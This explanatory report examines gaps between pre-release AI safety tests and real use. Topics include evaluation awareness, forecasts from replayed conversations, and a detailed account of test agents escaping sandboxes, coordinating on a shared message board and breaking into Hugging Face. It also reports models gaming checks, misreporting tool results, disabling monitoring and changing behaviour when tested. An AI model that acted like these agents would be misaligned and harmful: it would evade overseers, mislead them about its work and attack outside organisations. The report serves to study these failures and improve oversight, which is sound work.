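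The study is therefore better evidence of what a realistic test can do than of what benchmarks miss. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38% as the company fixed the errors callers found. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. Advice that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%. If the last version received a quarter of the calls and none revealed a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as about four severe errors in every 100,000 calls, by the rule of three.

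Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* says that more than 200 million live interactions confirm that patients get the same results as the nurses who pretended to be patients in testing. If that is right, it is an impressive case of test results carrying over to real use, but it is a company's claim about its own product. The agent's job is also much narrower than a general chatbot's, so the testers had fewer situations to cover.

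### Long conversations

Many tests consist of one question and one answer, while people may talk to a chatbot for hours. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training can degrade. A chatbot might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

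Long conversations carry more risk than single replies even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies, and this rate never changes. A conversation with 200 replies then has about a 2% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. A developer who tests single replies will correctly measure a rate of 0.01%, but this is far lower than the risk to somebody who talks to the chatbot all evening. If the safeguards do weaken during the conversation, the risk is above 2%.

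There is some evidence that models get worse as conversations go on. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models in mental-health conversations with synthetic patients and found that performance fell as the number of turns grew. The study measured skill, and safeguards could behave differently. But long conversations also accumulate details unrelated to the danger, and such details can be enough to disable a safeguard. You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* describes a test with a suicidal patient. ChatGPT's crisis message appeared every time when the scenario included only the relevant facts, but failed to appear when the testers added normal results from routine lab work.

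Testers can write only a tiny fraction of the long conversations that users might have with a model. If a user can take a conversation in ten directions at each turn, there are 10 billion possible conversations of ten turns. Each one also takes much longer to run and grade than a single question.

Some harms develop too slowly to appear in a single conversation. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that emotional dependence and the loss of skills build up over months of use, so static tests before release cannot detect them even in principle. This is true of static tests, but a developer could learn something about dependence by following a group of volunteers for six months before a general release. By then, its competitors would probably have released several newer models, and the results would describe an old one.

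### Abilities that users discover later

Tests can also understate what a model can do. Even if the model itself does not change after release, users keep finding better prompts and tools for it. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and some of these techniques also work on models already in use.

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each arithmetic word problem they gave a version of GPT-3 that was already available to customers. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. A tester who had asked the same questions without that sentence would have wrongly concluded that the model could barely solve them.

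Repetition has a similar effect. A model that solves each task once in 20 attempts on average will score about 5% on a test that allows one attempt per task. A user who can recognise a correct answer and lets the model try 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting one, if the attempts are independent. Repetition matters most for tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

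The exchange between user and model can also improve. A chatbot with the same medical knowledge might recover much of what Bean's participants lost if it asked questions the way a doctor does. Similarly, an uplift study that tests dangerous capabilities with beginners may understate what practised users will get out of the same model a year later.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore applies only to the prompts and tools available at the time of the test. Developers can repeat the test when a new technique appears, and they can restrict a model that runs on their own servers, much as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. They cannot restrict copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

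### How much better tests could fix

Much of the evidence that tests miss failures comes from other tests, which is a good argument for building better ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors of warm models by adding a few sentences to test questions, and testers found the failure of ChatGPT's crisis message by varying a scenario. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a model on the past records of 277 patients, chosen from a database of over two million adults. The model's errors came mainly from mishandling context, such as applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, rather than from a lack of knowledge about medicines. An exam on drug facts would have missed this, but testing on past records revealed it without putting patients at risk.

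Missing tests are easy to identify after a failure, so it is fairer to ask whether testers could have thought of them in time. OpenAI could have thought to test GPT-4o for sycophancy because it already knew about the problem, but it had no release test for it. It would have been much harder to test the effect of each user's stored memories.

Raman and colleagues used the data from Bean's trial to try to measure what could be gained from better tests. They started from the 95% that the models scored alone and made the conditions more realistic one step at a time.

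| Conditions | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a full description and the model answers | 95% | |
| Patients write a single message and the model answers | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and the model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients give the final answer themselves | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks could capture the first two drops, 31 points in all, if they used patients' own words and conversations of several turns. Results from CRAFT-MD, an earlier test of this type, are consistent with this conclusion. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI’s clinical communication skills* reports that four models did well on exam-style questions and worse in realistic conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which no collection of conversations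 records. The nearly even split comes from a single study, and Raman and colleagues warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

Unlike benchmarks, a trial like Bean's can measure those 30 points before a model's release. Bean's trial wasn't very expensive. Participants received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost much more. Time is probably the bigger obstacle. Data collection alone took nearly eight weeks, while SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release.

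The case for better tests is strong when testers can name the failure in advance and it shows up within a conversation or a short trial. It is weak for harms that take months to build up and for abilities that depend on techniques nobody has invented yet. Making test conversations more realistic, including by replaying real ones through a new model, doesn't help much with either.

Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer to test against. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) examines what a developer should do when specialists disagree about how a chatbot ought to respond to someone in distress because they hold different views of good care, rather than because any of them made a mistake. If the developer averages their ratings, a model that scores higher may only have moved closer to a compromise that none of the specialists would endorse.

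## Models that recognise tests, and forecasts from replayed conversations

Tests can also mislead when the model recognises them. Suppose a tester asks an AI agent to tidy a company's files and leaves a password in plain view to see whether the agent will use it. If the agent leaves the password alone because it has spotted the trap, the tester learns little about what it would do at a real company. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

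People who worry about evaluation awareness often make three claims: models can tell tests from real use, they think about being tested unprompted, and they behave differently as a result. There is good evidence that models can tell the difference and that some often think about being tested. The evidence that this changes their behaviour is the weakest, although a test result is misleading only if their behaviour changes.

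### Telling tests from real use

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best overall score was 0.83, and the best score on transcripts of agents was 0.95. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model will rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

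Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 models, most of them newer, and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, from a set the researchers picked to suit that model. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world, which helps distinguish tests from real use without mentioning tests.

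These scores partly reflect writing style. In real conversations, the choice of model writing the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed, and every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most genuine. The scores also show only how well models can recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

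Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can study that instead of asking the model questions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the activity of six open models on pairs of prompts, one stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They then used the difference in activity to sort real chats from the questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, at least one layer of the network separated the two with a score above 0.7.

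The models' answers rarely mentioned this distinction. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones did. A model may therefore detect a test internally even if its answers never mention it.

### Reasoning about being tested

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this text, known as the chain of thought, for remarks about tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting. Li and colleagues cite a similar rise during the training of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80%.

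It isn't always clear what situation the model's reasoning assumes. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. In one example OpenAI published, the model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". It may have learned to look for whatever earns a good grade without determining whether it was in a test.

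Counts of how often models mention being tested are best read as minimums for how often they recognise tests. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them.

### Does it change what they do?

The most direct way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is in a test and leave everything else the same. The blogger peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57%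 to 53%.

That is a big effect for one sentence, but it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the result tentative. The sentence may also have reminded the model to behave well, which could have lowered the rate even if the model already knew it was being tested.

Other researchers have changed models' internal activity directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which turning the internal signal for test awareness up or down changed how often models complied with harmful requests. This is evidence that test awareness affects compliance, though the intervention is artificial and can do other damage. When Heidari and colleagues turned their signal up or down too far, one model returned empty answers. *Disentangling* also cites studies in which models that mentioned a test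 refused more often and got better safety scores. That is weaker evidence, because a blatantly harmful request might cause a model both to mention a test and to refuse.

AI companies have published relatively little on how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic says it has so far had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model mentions tests much more than earlier ones did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for awareness inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour audit, it found awareness that seemed to shape one of the model's choices, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that readers can't tell from this figure whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.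 The figure also doesn't mean that the model would have misbehaved in those 43% of transcripts if it had thought the situations were real.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, since a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, including by attacking outside open-source projects. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If the model attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how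 it would behave in real use. But the institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond the limits set for them.

The perceived type of test also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to models treating a prompt as a test of their capabilities, and argues that an overall rate of test awareness is a poor guide to behaviour.

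So nobody can yet correct a test score for evaluation awareness, because neither the size nor the direction of the effect is known in general. Some evaluators have responded by drawing weaker conclusions. In one Apollo test, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given its high evaluation awareness and the short testing period. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model for this reason.

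### How deployment simulation works

Testers can sidestep much of this problem if their test conversations really are ordinary conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for doing this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
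2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

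Suppose a user spent three messages planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 and then asked for the total cost. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. If GPT-5.4 invents a hotel price, the grader records a fabricated fact. The method can find some failures that testers didn't anticipate, because nobody has to identify holiday budgets as a risky topic beforehand. Testers still need an audit or a grader that will recognise the failure.

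Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies had built on the models, so the results apply to a large part of OpenAI's traffic but not all of it.

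For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly forms of disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material. The rest were mainly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

### Do replays look like tests?

Replays look almost exactly like real use to a model. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it whether each one came from a test. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. The model seems to have recognised most of the traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model's abilities or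 asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2's reasoning showed a similar pattern. It mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays, compared with 26.8% of transcripts from a set of tests for scheming. That last figure is an average over very different tests. The rate was 44% in one about sabotaging a safety evaluation and zero in several others.

Somewhat surprisingly, replays aroused less suspicion than real use did. One commenter in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that these events are less common in replays.

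This comparison may make the method look slightly better than it is, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. A new model might come to treat that mismatch in style as a sign that it is being tested.

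### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, which uses difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), about the same as a coin toss.

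Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the test gave no prediction because no model had failed on any of the prompts. More importantly, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replays were right 20 times (74%) and the difficult prompts 16 times (59%), a much smaller lead than 92% against 54%.

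The replays also give an actual rate, which difficult prompts don't provide directly. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically come out as about 7 or 15. The worst forecasts were much further off. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

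| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the problem would triple. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays suggested that GPT-5.4 would nearly stop doing this, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was growing.

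The table also shows why a very simple forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model, did so well. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true, and three behaviours largely determined the result. The replays' success with tool results almost exactly offset their failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

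Many kinds of misbehaviour were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, so assuming no change often worked well. Replays were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This favours replays, because a forecast is most valuable when something is about to change. However, the developer learns which behaviours changed this much only after release.

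### When the forecasts were made

OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, the researchers made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so they could not have tailored the change in method to the results. They later corrected mistakes in the figures for both rivals, by which time they knew the outcomes.

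The revisions affect how strong the evidence looks. The original forecasts scored better on average than the difficult prompts, but a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. That figure was 0.6% for the April forecasts and 4.7% after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say this final result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the rival's figures after seeing the outcomes. None of the three versions clearly beat the assumption of no change. The forecasts OpenAI made before the release therefore did not demonstrably beat either rival.

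The researchers could find this sobering result only because they had written down their forecasts and the rules for scoring them. Most pre-release tests never produce a number that anyone can later check against real use.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can misestimate a new model's failure rate because users write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one, or because the replay conditions differ slightly from those in the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Users had written those messages to GPT-5.4 itself, so any difference between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from the replay conditions or from chance.

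The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, that is good news, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how users will change. Measuring how much the fix helped will require another round of forecasts.

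The accuracy of the forecasts still depends on which conversations are replayed. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions after release, which could explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts.

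### Agents are harder to replay

An agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and what it does next depends on what they return. By the time the task is replayed, the files may have changed and a website may have moved. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would make the replay realistic, but the model could then delete real data or leak secrets during the test.

OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the agent's tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. The simulator could see what had happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up how tools had responded in other conversations, and use network services with read-only access. The researchers then showed a third model the real and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated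 version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

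This time the replays were easier to recognise. The judge picked the simulated version as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. OpenAI considers the judge's figure more informative, because several models had produced the original tasks. But a replay that the judge mistakes for real may still be recognised as a test by the model whose behaviour it is supposed to measure.

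OpenAI also dropped every task in which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is partly reassuring, but it can't rule out unspoken awareness like that which Heidari and colleagues found inside open models. Developers will probably have to keep improving their replays just to keep up with improving models.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

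Only the company that runs a chatbot has its recent conversations, but regulators, insurers and academics could replay public ones instead. In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time.

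Replaying WildChat conversations works surprisingly well given their age. In the companion study, Sheahan and Carroll report that about two-thirds of the chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The replays could still reveal a fault that didn't exist when people wrote the chats. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, and did it about as often on WildChat as in real use.

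The big exception is work with tools, where the errors were far larger. Outsiders can use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot gives hateful answers, but not how often an agent misreports its work. Misreporting is becoming more important to measure as people hand more of their work to agents.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. This suggests that outsiders are limited more by their lack of recent conversations.

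Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. Some of what models do in ordinary chats may carry over to dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. In the second case, neither ranking is much use for judging rare and serious faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also admit that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

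A harder problem is that outsiders can't check their own forecasts. We know that forecasts from WildChat are off by a factor of about 2.4 for OpenAI's models because OpenAI compared them with its private data. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models. An outsider who used it to test one of those models couldn't tell whether the forecast was off by a factor of two or twenty. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies check public collections against their own traffic and publish the results, so that outsiders would know how far to trust the collections without seeing private conversations. Regulators and insurers would still have to take the company's word for the comparison unless an independent auditor could check it.

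### Rare and new failures

Replays cannot measure rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy, but they haven't yet shown that it works here. OpenAI still regards red-teaming and targeted tests as necessary for rare failures.

The evidence that replays can find new kinds of failure is thin. Williams and colleagues know of only one important new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, across the releases they studied. Their audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release, but they established this afterwards, and the fault was unusually common. A problem as widespread as GPT-4o's sycophancy would probably also show up in replays, if the auditor recognised agreeable answers as a problem. Subtle faults may be harder to catch, because graders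 often rely on the model's reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information.

The method also stops after one reply, whereas in real use the conversation continues and a small fault can grow. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but the researchers were forecasting the rates of faults that a grader can see in a single reply. The old conversations also contain the jailbreaks that people tried on the old model, but after release attackers will look for ones that work on the new model.

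Replaying old conversations is least useful when a company gives a model a new ability. Suppose a chatbot can make payments from users' bank accounts for the first time. None of the earlier conversations contains a request to pay a bill, so the company could replay them all without learning how often the chatbot will send money to the wrong person.

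## Failures that happen before any release

A developer's own researchers and staff are usually the first to let a model use a new ability. The model may run inside the company for months before customers get it, and it can do damage there too.

### Where deployment begins

A model can fail in use before its release if the company that built it is already using it internally. This internal deployment, which may happen before release or without any release, is left out when deployment is defined, as it usually is, as beginning with public release. If a company's engineers let an unreleased model maintain their servers and it deletes the wrong database, the model has failed in use even though no customer has ever seen it.

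Internal deployment differs from testing mainly in purpose. A tester may give a model the same coding task as an engineer would, but to see what the model does rather than to use the code. If the model has the same access in both cases, it can do the same damage.

Companies now use unreleased models on a large scale. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by early April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has begun to examine this kind of use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, looking at each company as a whole rather than at a particular model.

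### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sealed environments without internet access.

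OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the first signs to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get out of its environment and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

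On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and crashed it. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Others at the company had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June.

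By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. OpenAI had treated the outage as a software fault and fixed it. But it had trained the main model during the weeks when agents had a message board and a way onto the internet, and the model's agents looked for both again. Stopping the run on 27 June might therefore only have delayed the break-in, unless staff had also recognised a problem with the model.

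Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but didn't know which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

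OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster there. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

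OpenAI staff had therefore seen the first warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. Models often cheat on tests, mostly by looking up answers on public websites, so another case may not have seemed urgent at the time. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what kind of behaviour to look for. Alerts also achieve little if staff let the run continue, as they did after the alert on 27 June.

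### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

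Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out answers that would have passed if submitted. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get test solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

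METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. They knew they were in a test, but this did not stop them from attacking a company they knew was real and outside the test.

### A model that was never meant for release

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model, so a duty triggered by release, such as publishing test results, would never have applied to the model that did most of the damage. Such a duty would have come too late even for a model intended for release, because the damage happened during the kind of testing that developers do before deciding whether to release a model.

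The duty might not have helped much with GPT-5.6 Sol either. Customers could already use that model, but the agents ran a version without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work. A rule limited to the product customers receive would not cover that version.

Regulators also cannot easily rely on what a company intends to do with a model. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release". A week later, it added that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The correction may be accurate, but outsiders could not check it, and a company can change its plans.

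Research models can also be closely related to products. On 19 July, agents running on a second internal model regained administrator access to the shared service at OpenAI, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI did not intend to release that model either, but it belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release. The two models had different post-training. METR did not examine whether the main research model might have contributed to later products, for example by generating training data.

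### Was the test riskier than the product?

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. When OpenAI tested its cybersecurity filters on high-risk answers from ExploitGym, the filters flagged them. OpenAI also found that running the test with the software and standing instructions of Codex, its coding agent, could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than a hundredth of its previous level. Another safeguard, auto-review, uses a second model to check risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

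METR's investigation offers only limited support for this, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They do say in a note that the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. When they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, the filters interfered with this work, and OpenAI had to give them unfiltered access. If the filters react to people studying the attack, they would probably have reacted to the attack itself.

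METR's report is much stronger evidence about what the agents did than about whether safeguards would have stopped them. Its evidence about what they did also has limits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

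OpenAI's claim is probably right for ordinary customers. The test combined impossible tasks with missing filters, and it gave some agents far more room to reason than OpenAI's products allow. This made the test riskier than the product, which is the reverse of the usual evaluation gap.

But the claim doesn't show that the products are safe enough. OpenAI describes the experiments with Codex's instructions and auto-review as preliminary, and it recommends auto-review to customers, so some may be working without it. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small at scale. If a product handles a hundred times as many comparable tasks as the test did, a hundredth of the failure rate produces the same number of attacks. (Most customers don't ask for anything like ExploitGym, which helps a lot.)

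Some customers also use models under conditions much closer to those of the test. Anthropic is now writing safety practices for the partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. The main model in the Hugging Face attack would never have had a product's safeguards, because OpenAI never planned to put it in a product.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to other tests because the incidents depended on a particular mistake. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had left its test environment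 connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

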